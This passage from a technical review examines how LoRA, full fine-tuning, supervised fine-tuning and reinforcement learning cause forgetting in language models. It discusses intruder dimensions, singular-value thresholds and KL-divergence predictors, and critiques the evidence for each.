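The researchers examined Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. The LoRA models had intruders at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2048 model trained on mathematics had none. In the researchers' own RoBERTa models, LoRA consistently produced intruders at ranks up to 16, and few or none at rank 64. The fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their ten strongest directions, even at cutoffs of 0.6 to 0.9, where many more directions qualify as intruders than at low cutoffs. Four LoRA variants, including PiSSA and VeRA, also produced intruders,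 and changing the random seed made almost no difference.

Code was a partial exception. When the researchers looked beyond the ten strongest directions of the Llama models, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced similar numbers of unfamiliar directions. They attributed this to the large shift from ordinary language to code.

Intruders form gradually. During training, an intruder's singular value grows and its direction keeps changing, so it climbs the ranking of singular directions. At rank 8, training on more data produced more intruders. When the researchers froze the thin matrix A, with all its singular values equal, and trained only B, the number of strong intruders dropped sharply. They suspect that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the difference between strong and weak directions. For example, if one direction is twice as strong as another in both matrices, and the matrices'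 directions line up, it is four times as strong in the product.

The decline in intruders at higher ranks may be partly due to lower learning rates. In the RoBERTa experiments, the researchers set α to 2r and held the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the rank-1 models trained at 64 times the learning rate of the rank-64 models. In their sweep at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders. A comparison that tuned the learning rate separately at each rank would distinguish its effect from that of rank.

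An update with a high nominal rank can also be concentrated in relatively few directions. With α fixed at 8, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank, and the entropy-based effective rank of a rank-768 update was mostly below 50. It was more than 100 when α was set to 2r, and more than 400 for full fine-tuning.

### Shrinking the intruders

Models with more intruders forget more. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa models at rank 8, varying the learning rate and the length of training, and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.97 between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text. The correlation was 0.59 across the Llama models. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either case. But longer training at a higher learning rate enlarges the whole update, so something other than the intruders might be causing the forgetting.

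To test for causation, the researchers edited the tuned weights. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with singular value λ, output direction y and input direction z, and rescaled it by a factor k:

W edited = W + (k − 1)·λyzᵀ

Setting k = 1 changes nothing, and setting k = 0 removes the intruder. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the new task, then the percentage change in forgetting, measured as the extra loss on pretraining text that fine-tuning caused.

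| Model | k = 0.9 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, r = 8 | +0.1 / −13.0 | 0.0 / −33.2 | −0.6 / −45.0 | −1.6 / −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, inference, r = 1 | 0.0 / −5.1 | −0.6 / −11.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −8.3 / −14.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, r = 16 | 0.0 / −10.5 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −6.6 / −40.4 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, r = 256 | −0.8 / −5.2 | +0.5 / −15.5 | +1.8 / −25.2 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
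| Llama-2-7B, code, r = 16 | +0.1 / −4.1 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −0.6 / −24.4 | −1.6 / −37.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, code, r = 256 | −1.6 / −2.8 | −0.9 / −7.0 | −1.3 / −10.2 | −4.3 / −12.8 |

In all twelve edited models, shrinking the intruder dimensions by 30% reduced forgetting by 4% to 33% and accuracy by at most 2.7%. Larger cuts sometimes lowered accuracy substantially, especially at low ranks, where the strongest intruder dimension makes up much of what the adapter learned.

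A modest reduction in the intruders' strength gives much of the benefit of a large one, as the curvature formula would suggest. If the old loss grows with the square of an intruder's strength, reducing that strength by 30% removes about half of the intruder's contribution, because 0.7² is 0.49. The new task may need only part of the original strength. In the RoBERTa model for duplicate questions, shrinking the intruders to 0.7 of their original strength reduced forgetting nearly two thirds as much as shrinking them to 0.1 did.

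As a control, the researchers shrank a neighbouring singular direction of similar strength that came from the base model. Forgetting got worse, so shrinking just any strong direction does not help. But shrinking part of the pretrained weights was bound to do harm. A more relevant control would have shrunk another part of the update by the same amount, to test whether intruders do more damage than the rest of ΔW for their size. Without that test, the experiment shows that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models, but not that an update is harmful because its directions are new.

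Much of the forgetting also remained after the edits. Even at k = 0.1, forgetting fell by at most 52% in any RoBERTa model. Weaker intruders may account for some of the rest, since the researchers edited only the strongest one in each matrix.

### Six tasks in a row

In the six-task sequence where LoRA forgot faster than full fine-tuning, Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained the model's classification head before each test. The head is the small final layer that turns the model's internal representation into an answer. The lost accuracy therefore reflects changes in the representation that retraining the head could not repair, though a stronger intervention might still recover it.

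Each task left its own intruders in the merged LoRA weights, while the strong directions of the fully fine-tuned model still matched the base model's. The researchers attribute LoRA's faster forgetting to this build-up, so they favour keeping a separate adapter for each task over merging them all. The shrinking experiment makes their explanation plausible, but they did not test whether shrinking the accumulated intruders restored performance on the old tasks. The learning rate could again be the cause instead, because the lowest ranks, which forgot the most, were trained at the highest rates.

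*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports a much weaker effect of rank. When successive tasks used nearly perpendicular directions, forgetting was nearly identical at ranks from 1 to 32. The paper attributes this to LoRA's gradients, which had an effective rank near 1 whatever the nominal rank, so the extra directions did little. On real benchmarks, forgetting was only approximately independent of rank, with a standard deviation across ranks of 10% to 19% of the average. If most adapters work through about one direction per matrix, that direction's strength and its overlap with older tasks should predict forgetting better than the nominal rank does.

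### An objection to the cosine

*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2026) points out that the cosine between old and new singular directions can change even when the network's function does not. In a network with two hidden units, swapping the units along with their outgoing connections leaves every output unchanged, but the largest cosine between any old direction and any new one is then only about 0.74. The minimum possible in two dimensions is about 0.71, so by this measure the swap looks almost as drastic as any change could be.

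The objection shows that a new singular direction does not by itself prove forgetting. It is weaker against the experiments on trained models, because fine-tuning starts from the base model and there is no obvious reason for it to reorder the model's units, and because the shrinking experiment measured the old loss directly.

Wang and colleagues propose a replacement based on subspaces. They keep the strongest output directions of W₀, enough to account for a chosen share of its squared Frobenius norm. A direction of the tuned matrix is an intruder if very little of its squared length lies in the subspace spanned by those directions. Reordering units can change this measure because it rotates the subspace too, although Wang and colleagues argue that it cannot. In their example, the strongest direction alone accounts for more than 99% of the squared norm. After the swap, only about 55% of the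 new strongest direction's squared length lies along the old one.

Their fine-tuning method, VeFA, multiplies each input feature by a trained scale:

W = W₀(I + Λ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves inputs unchanged, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of trained numbers, so the update can only produce outputs that W₀ could already produce. After tuning CLIP on each of several small image datasets, the researchers measured its accuracy on other datasets. Average accuracy changed by −1.1 to −14.1 points with LoRA and by +2.0 to −2.3 points with VeFA. VeFA also matched or slightly exceeded LoRA's average accuracy on the tasks used for tuning. But VeFA trained a quarter as many numbers, so its updates may have differed in size as well as direction.

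Projecting LoRA updates onto the base subspace often restored some of the accuracy lost on other tasks. This is closer to a causal test, but projection also shrinks the update by removing part of it.

Their theory gives no reason to expect intruders to be especially harmful. It covers a single linear layer with squared error, where the rise in the old loss depends only on the average squared length of ΔWx. They split ΔW into a part with outputs inside the base subspace and a part with outputs outside it, and both parts add to the loss. Because squared length does not depend on direction, an output outside the subspace does no more harm than an equally long one inside. The harm does depend on the update's input directions, but both definitions of an intruder use only output directions. The theory does not cover deep networks, where later layers may respond very differently to familiar and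 unfamiliar outputs.

### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate the strength at which an update should produce an intruder. Shuttleworth and colleagues had given only a rough condition, that a random direction becomes an intruder once its strength exceeds the largest singular value of the base matrix. The critical strength can be lower than that value because the update combines with directions already in the matrix.

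The derivation starts from an update of rank one:

W = W₀ + θpqᵀ

The base matrix W₀ has n rows and m columns, with n ≤ m. Its singular values, from largest to smallest, are σ₁ to σₙ, with output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ. The update has strength θ and maps inputs along the unit vector q to outputs along the unit vector p.

Suppose that λ is a singular value of the tuned matrix, with output direction y and input direction z. By the definition of singular directions, Wz = λy and Wᵀy = λz. Writing W out in full gives

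W₀z + θ(q·z)p = λy

W₀ᵀy + θ(p·y)q = λz

The quantities q·z and p·y are two unknown numbers. Solving for y and z along each base direction, and substituting the results back into q·z and p·y, leaves two linear equations in these two numbers. For λ different from every σᵢ, they have a nonzero solution only if

(1/θ − X)² = P × Q

where

P = sum over i of (p·uᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

Q = sum over i of (q·vᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²), plus h/λ

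X = sum over i of (p·uᵢ)(q·vᵢ) σᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

and h is the squared length of the part of q that lies outside all the vᵢ. For a square matrix, h is zero. So far the result is exact.

The next step assumes that p and q have no special relation to the base matrix, as if someone had drawn them at random. The squared overlap of p with each uᵢ is then about 1/n, and that of q with each vᵢ about 1/m. The terms of X have random signs and roughly cancel. For a square matrix, P and Q both become

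φ(λ) = (1/n) × sum over i of λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

and the condition simplifies to φ(λ) = 1/θ. For a matrix with more columns than rows, it is φ(λ)·[cφ(λ) + (1 − c)/λ] = 1/θ², where c = n/m.

Above the largest base singular value σ₁, the function φ falls steadily towards zero as λ grows. The equation can therefore have a solution above σ₁ only if 1/θ is smaller than the value of φ at the edge of the spectrum. This gives the critical strength for a square matrix:

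θ̄ = 1/φ(λ₀), with λ₀ just above σ₁

A stronger update creates a new largest singular value whose output direction is partly aligned with p, while a weaker one leaves the largest singular values roughly unchanged. Because p is almost perpendicular to every uᵢ, the new direction will usually count as an intruder.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the general result for random matrices. Their theorem applies in the limit of very large matrices, when the update has fixed rank and its directions are independent of the base matrix. For a square matrix of independent random numbers whose largest singular value is 2, the critical strength is 1, half of what the rough condition would require. An update of strength 1.5 creates a singular value of about 2.17, and about 56% of the squared length of its output direction lies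 along p.

A real weight matrix has a finite list of singular values, so φ is infinite at σ₁ and the formula gives a threshold of zero there. Xie and Alanwar therefore have to evaluate it at a point slightly above σ₁. Moving that point between 0.01% and 3% above σ₁ changed the threshold by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of the base models they studied, and 3.4 to 4.3 in two others. Because the point is a free choice, they claim only that the formula has no fitted parameters.

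To apply this to LoRA, they multiply a trained adapter by a scale s:

W = W₀ + s(α/r)BA

At s = 1 the model has the adapter as trained. The adapter's strongest direction reaches the threshold at

s* = θ̄ / (largest singular value of (α/r)BA)

An s* below 1 means that the trained adapter is already past the threshold in that layer. The base weights alone determine θ̄, so anyone can compute it before training. But s* also depends on how strong the adapter becomes, which must be measured after training or estimated from an earlier run.

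### Tests on 18 adapters

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The adapters had ranks of 16 or 256 and were trained for 1,000 steps on mathematics or general instructions. For each of 9,840 combinations of adapter and weight matrix, they tried 25 scales covering a hundredfold range and recorded the first at which an intruder appeared, using a cosine cutoff of 0.5. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases.

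Their own comparisons with two simpler estimates make that figure less impressive. Thresholds within one adapter are similar, so assigning every layer the adapter's median measured threshold was right in 83% of cases. Computing this median requires the measurements that the formula is supposed to predict, but its success shows how lenient the factor of two is. The rough condition based on σ₁ alone was right in 71% of cases and ordered the layers slightly better than the formula did (Spearman correlation 0.72 versus 0.66).

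Other results support the formula more strongly. Given one layer with an intruder at s = 1 and one without, it ranked the two correctly 89% of the time on average. A few isolated large singular values tended to make its thresholds too high, so the researchers also computed thresholds without these outliers and took the geometric mean of the two. This mean was within a factor of two in 98% of cases. They chose it after seeing the results for their own adapters, but it was this accurate in 99.7% of cases on six adapters that other people had trained. The formula also worked for Mamba, a language model without attention, so intruders also occur outside attention layers.

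Intruders typically appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the original formula predicted. The formula did not account for trained updates not being random, or for an adapter having several directions, any of which may produce the first intruder. Allowing for both reduced the typical gap to about 5%.

The researchers then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as they scaled each adapter up:

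| Adapter | Median measured threshold | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, r = 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, r = 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

The Llama model's ability to predict ordinary text declined slowly at first and then collapsed. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) study a toy model of attention that treats the tokens of a text as interacting particles and a LoRA update as a low-rank disturbance to their motion. Their analysis suggests a similarly sharp transition to forgetting as the disturbance grows, and another as the number of layers grows.

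Across 16 adapters, Xie and Alanwar found a Spearman correlation of 0.86 between the median threshold and the scale at which perplexity first exceeded 1.5 times its base value. But a large adapter needs less scaling both to cross the threshold and to damage the model, whatever the mechanism, and this alone would produce a positive correlation. The two scales also matched less closely in a second batch of models, where perplexity exceeded 1.5 times its base value at scales from 0.28 to 2.97 times the median threshold. Some of those models forgot a good deal while most of their layers still had no intruders.

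### Crossing the threshold, or just getting larger?

To separate the effect of crossing the threshold from the effect of update size, Xie and Alanwar scaled up only the layers above the threshold, then only those below it, adding the same total Frobenius norm each time. On the rank-256 Mistral adapter, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the layers above the threshold and to 39 when they scaled those below it, which they describe as a 240-fold difference in damage. On Qwen and Llama, scaling the layers above the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as scaling those below it.

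The Mistral figure is a poor measure of the effect's size. The base model has 224 weight matrices, and 221 were above the threshold, which left only three for the other side of the comparison. Matching the norm meant enlarging those three enormously. The researchers partly acknowledge this, noting that some layers were forced past their own thresholds, and they think the true difference is even larger as a result. But the comparison is also between a change spread over almost the whole network and one confined to three matrices, and that could matter whether or not thresholds exist.

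Perplexity also exaggerates the contrast, because it is the exponential of the loss. The increase in loss differed by a factor of about 3.6. The Qwen comparison is more balanced, with 143 matrices on one side and 53 on the other, and its ratio of 1.56 is probably more informative. Even that ratio may partly reflect which layers are above the threshold, since some layers may matter more for old text for other reasons.

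A further experiment compared artificial updates of the same Frobenius norm in about 24 Qwen matrices. Updates concentrated in one random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at the predicted scale. Spreading the same norm over 16 random directions raised that scale by a factor of three. Updates along the strongest base directions produced no intruders at any size. These results confirm that intruders depend on an update's concentration and direction as well as its total size, but the experiment did not measure forgetting. The band-by-band results of Quercia and colleagues suggest that an update along a strong base direction can do harm even when the cosine test does not detect it.

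Xie and Alanwar also used the thresholds to limit training. They lowered α separately for each layer so that the strongest direction would end at about 0.7 of the critical strength. On Mistral, this cut the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, with no loss on the new task. But lowering α equally in every layer, to the same average strength, worked about as well. The per-layer version had a 16% advantage in perplexity, but there was no clear difference in benchmark accuracy.

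Halving the learning rate did slightly better than either. Perplexity rose by only 1.12, and the model scored 68.8% on GSM8K, compared with 64.6% under the original recipe. The share of layers with intruders fell from 91% to 27%. The researchers present the threshold as a way to tell in advance how strong an adapter a model can tolerate, and they acknowledge that other settings can achieve the same reduction. That is a reasonable claim for a practical tool, but the adapter's overall size could explain the forgetting nearly as well as the intruders do, because each successful change made the whole adapter smaller.

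In the same test on Qwen, smaller updates seem to have helped even though most layers had not crossed the threshold. The median layer was at less than half the threshold, so the theory predicted little benefit from a lower learning rate. That was right in absolute terms, since there was almost no forgetting to prevent. But halving the rate still cut the rise in perplexity by 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14, which is close to the reduction the per-layer limits achieved on Mistral.

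### Full fine-tuning stays far below the threshold

For comparison, Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The updates were diffuse, with effective ranks of about 385 and 345. Outside the strongest base directions, the update's largest singular value had a median of 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama, and it was below the critical strength in all 420 matrices.

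The researchers attribute the difference to LoRA packing a comparable amount of change into fewer directions. Spreading the change over more directions probably can't explain so large a gap by itself. An update with an effective rank of 385 still has a largest singular value of at least 1/√385, or about a twentieth, of its Frobenius norm. For the full update to be 200 times weaker than an adapter at the threshold, it must also have been about ten times smaller overall, unless a large part of it lay in the strong base directions that this measurement left out. An obvious reason for a smaller update would be a lower learning rate, which is standard for full fine-tuning.

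At these distances from the threshold, intruders cannot explain the forgetting caused by full fine-tuning, which is often worse than LoRA's, as it was in the RoBERTa comparison. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend that, when two models are equally accurate on the new task, users choose the one with fewer intruders. This is sensible advice for comparing two LoRA models, but in their RoBERTa experiments it would have favored the fully fine-tuned model over the LoRA model, even though the fully fine-tuned model had forgotten more.

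## Change in outputs against change in weights as a predictor of forgetting

Full fine-tuning causes forgetting while producing almost no intruder dimensions, so its forgetting needs another explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the tuned model's answers on the new task have moved from the base model's, and that the size of the weight change predicts forgetting poorly. This is the most direct challenge to the claim that old knowledge survives because updates are small.

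### Equal learning, unequal forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires calling the right program with the right inputs. They trained some models with SFT and others with RL on the same prompts. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. In RL, the model got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

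The researchers trained dozens of models with RL and SFT under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old tasks. As accuracy on the new task rose, RL left the old scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the old tasks. SFT had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

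In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. RL raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

### Eleven predictors in a small network

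RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared predictors of forgetting in a three-layer network with about 536,000 weights. They first trained it on two tasks, using 500 images for each. In ParityMNIST, the network is given a handwritten digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. In FashionMNIST, it classifies pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned the network on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

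This task has many correct solutions because any label with the same parity as the digit counts as correct. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. RL rewarded any label with the right parity. Each method produced about 500 results, from 15 learning rates, two schedules and checkpoints from the middle of training.

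The best predictor was the forward KL divergence, averaged over inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = sum over answers y of π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to answer y, and π(y) is the tuned model's probability. Suppose the base model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02, and two tuned models both raise the total for the even labels to 0.99. The first spreads this total equally over the even labels, and its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.14. The second puts 0.95 on the label 0 and 0.01 on each of the other even labels, and its KL divergence is about 2.01. The two models are equally accurate, but the second gives very little probability to most of the answers that the base model would have given.

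The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains:

| Measure | Meaning | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | How much worse the tuned model predicts the base model's answers than the base model does | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | The same with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute changes in answer probabilities | 0.80 |
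| Output change, L2 | Straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | The most the update can stretch an input of length one | 0.58 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | Squared weight changes, with more weight on those that affect old-task outputs strongly | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | Sum of the absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | Straight-line distance between the hidden activations before and after tuning | 0.55 |
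| Activation change, L1 | Sum of the absolute changes in hidden activations | 0.52 |

The other two candidates, the sparsity and rank of the update, have no R², and neither distinguished RL from SFT in 32-bit training.

The low values for weight change are informative because the learning rates varied by a factor of more than 300. Higher rates tend to increase both update size and forgetting, which should have made size look like a good predictor. The choice of output measure also matters, since the L2 distance between outputs predicted forgetting no better than two of the weight measures. KL divergence rises steeply when a previously common answer becomes very rare, which the L2 distance hardly reflects.

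A single R² for all methods can also be low even when the size of the update predicts forgetting well within each method. This could happen if SFT and RL each followed their own curve. Shenfeld and colleagues report that pattern for activations. For weights, they report a weak correlation, with some large changes causing no forgetting and some small ones causing it. They did not test the plain Frobenius norm or any effective rank as a predictor.

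In the language models, a quadratic curve in forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. They don't report a similar table of weight measures for language models, so the full comparison is available only for the small network.

### Why training on the model's own answers keeps KL low

RL trains on answers the model has just produced, so it can only reinforce answers the model already gives with some probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer A 30% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, the model ends up giving A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. If SFT instead trains it on demonstrations that always give B, it ends up giving B 100% of the time.

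The first outcome is the closest to the original model of all those that are always correct. To show this, Shenfeld and colleagues write p for the original distribution and q for any distribution that contains only correct answers. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p among correct answers) − log p(correct)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so KL(q‖p) is lowest when q keeps the original proportions among the correct answers. In the example, the divergence is 0.92 for the 75:25 mixture and 2.30 for always answering B.

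"RL's Razor" proves that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the original model, under conditions that, as the paper acknowledges, neural networks don't generally meet. The theorem measures closeness by reverse KL, but that matters little in the small network, where forward and reverse KL both predict forgetting well.

To find out which part of RL reduces forgetting, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained on the model's own answers, one of them using only the correct ones. The other two trained on outside answers, and one also used wrong answers as examples to avoid. Both methods that trained on the model's own answers caused less forgetting and had lower KL, whether or not they used wrong answers. Chen and colleagues also traced the advantage to training on the model's own answers. In their experiments, removing RL's explicit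 KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

This protection has limits. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT's objective drew probability away from the old curve, while RL's mostly moved the new curve and left the old one in place. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when the old and new parts are well separated, RL's objective puts only exponentially small pressure on an old part that is already correct. But in Chen and colleagues' simulation, RL also began to forget when the target was further away, and it forgot slightly more than SFT when the model had only one bell curve.

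### SFT data that beat RL

If KL matters more than the algorithm, SFT should forget as little as RL when its data lead to a solution equally close to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on ParityMNIST by calculating the best possible label distribution for each image. They set the probability of every wrong label to zero, kept the base model's proportions among the correct ones, and drew the training labels from the result. SFT on these oracle labels preserved more of the network's ability to classify clothing than RL did, and gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting of any method tested. SFT on labels from a network already trained with RL matched RL's trade-off.

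These results make it unlikely that the RL algorithm itself protects old knowledge. But a similar method failed to prevent forgetting in language models. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the base model and used the correct ones for SFT. With enough samples, this would give the same target as the oracle labels. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct nevertheless lost 34.6 points on other tasks after this training on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after RL, and its KL was about ten times higher. The model had evidently moved well beyond its target, perhaps by memorizing the sampled answers. In tests on two Qwen models, there was little or no forgetting when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each epoch. Training on data that resemble the base model's answers is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if the model still moves far from those answers.

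### KL is an effect of the weight change

A tuned model's answers differ from the base model's only because its weights differ, so new-task KL and forgetting are both effects of the weight update. One can therefore predict the other without causing it. For example, training the small network on clothes with wrong labels would ruin its old skill but might barely change its answers about digits, in which case new-task KL would be low despite severe forgetting. New-task KL is a useful indicator in ordinary fine-tuning because all the training data come from the new task, so changes in old answers are side effects of changes in new ones.

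The oracle experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because changing the labels also changes the update. A better test would compare models with updates of the same size but different KL, and models with the same KL but updates of different sizes. The ParityMNIST experiment has about 500 results per method, so it should include many such pairs.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the relevant KL is the one on old tasks, and that new-task KL can stand in for it only when the two kinds of input are similar. They prove that

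drop in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × KL per token / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length and the KL is measured on the old task. The guarantee is very loose for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, limiting the drop to five percentage points would require a KL of at most 0.000005 per token.

They also relate this KL directly to the weights. For a small change δ in all the weights,

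KL on the old task ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher matrix, which records how strongly the model's answer probabilities depend on the weights. A change in outputs is therefore a change in weights, measured in a way that accounts for direction. Shenfeld and colleagues' Fisher-weighted measure used inputs from the old task, so it should have approximated this quantity, yet its R² was only 0.58. One possible reason is that the higher learning rates took the network outside the range where the formula is accurate. Another is that the measure may have ignored interactions between weights, as practical versions usually do. Either way, the low score counts against simple summaries of the weight change more than against weight-based explanations in general.

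### How well the result replicates

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. Each cell below gives the forward KL on the new task, then the average points lost on other tasks.

| Model and training | Instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic (Countdown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SFT on own answers | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
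| Llama 1B, SFT on a larger model's answers | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, RL | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on own answers | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on a larger model's answers | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, RL | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The low correlation seems to come mainly from combining tasks with very different KL values. The correlation is 0.52 across these 18 results, but within each task it is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. KL summed over a whole answer grows with the answer's length, which could be why the Countdown values are so high. A KL of 35 is harmless on Countdown, while a KL of 3 on MMLU goes with a loss of 14 points, so KL can't serve as a universal scale of forgetting.

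Even within a task, most of the correlation comes from the difference between RL and SFT. In four of six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT on the same model and task, the one with the higher KL caused less forgetting.

Other 2026 results are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) trained models on invented news articles, with and without a penalty on KL divergence from the base model. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the penalty prevented nearly all the loss in mathematical ability, but the model also learned less of the news. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following score fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without the penalty and to 64.9 with it.

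*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had drifted almost equally far, by 0.01093 and 0.01092. The first was trained with SFT and kept 83% of its old performance. The second generated its own answers, learned from the first model's feedback on them, and kept 95%. The experiment was small and used a measure of distance other than KL, but it suggests that the amount of output drift alone is not enough to predict forgetting.

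Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report the opposite ordering in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They also tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, and their RL model forgot less than their SFT model despite a larger KL divergence from the base model. They measured KL on old tasks and started RL from the SFT model, so this isn't a direct replication. They also give no KL values, so the size of the discrepancy is unknown.

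### Is RL's advantage partly a matter of settings?

RL can also cause substantial forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO, a common form of RL, average accuracy fell from 59.3% immediately after training on each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The drop with RL was about half as large as with SFT, but far larger than in the single-task experiments.

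SFT can also cause much less forgetting than these comparisons suggest. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated Chen and colleagues' most severe case, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU. With different settings, SFT matched RL's gain and caused essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced forgetting on old tasks by 9.27 points, while performance on the new task was 1.03 points lower. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers, but it couldn't reach the same performance on the new task. Smaller batches may explain part of the difference, since they allow more training steps in the same number of epochs.

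Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't have to train on its own answers to avoid forgetting. This counts strongly against RL as the explanation, but less against KL divergence, because gentler SFT probably also keeps KL low. The source of the SFT data matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own answers were presumably more like the demonstrations.

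### What remains of size and rank

Comparisons between RL and SFT can't by themselves show whether output change or weight change matters more, because output change and weight change usually increase together. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL did in every layer, and attributed SFT's greater forgetting to the size of its updates. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, that forgetting depends on how much the outputs change, fits this result equally well.

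The ParityMNIST comparison is evidence that an update's total size alone doesn't explain forgetting, since updates of similar size could cause very different amounts of it. But it doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because a small enough update must leave the outputs nearly unchanged, and the spectral norm still explained more than half of the variation.

Which weights change also seems to matter. Luo and colleagues penalized further changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. Accuracy after the five tasks rose from 55.9% to 67.3%, and the model learned new tasks almost as well. Penalizing the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. This is evidence that the location of the changes matters more than their size, but not proof, because penalizing the weights that move most may also shrink the whole update more than penalizing random ones.

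The evidence on rank is narrower. RL and SFT both produced full-rank updates but differed in how much forgetting they caused, so RL doesn't need a low-rank update to preserve old abilities. Because rank didn't vary, this comparison can't show whether rank predicts forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the effect of imposing different ranks with LoRA.

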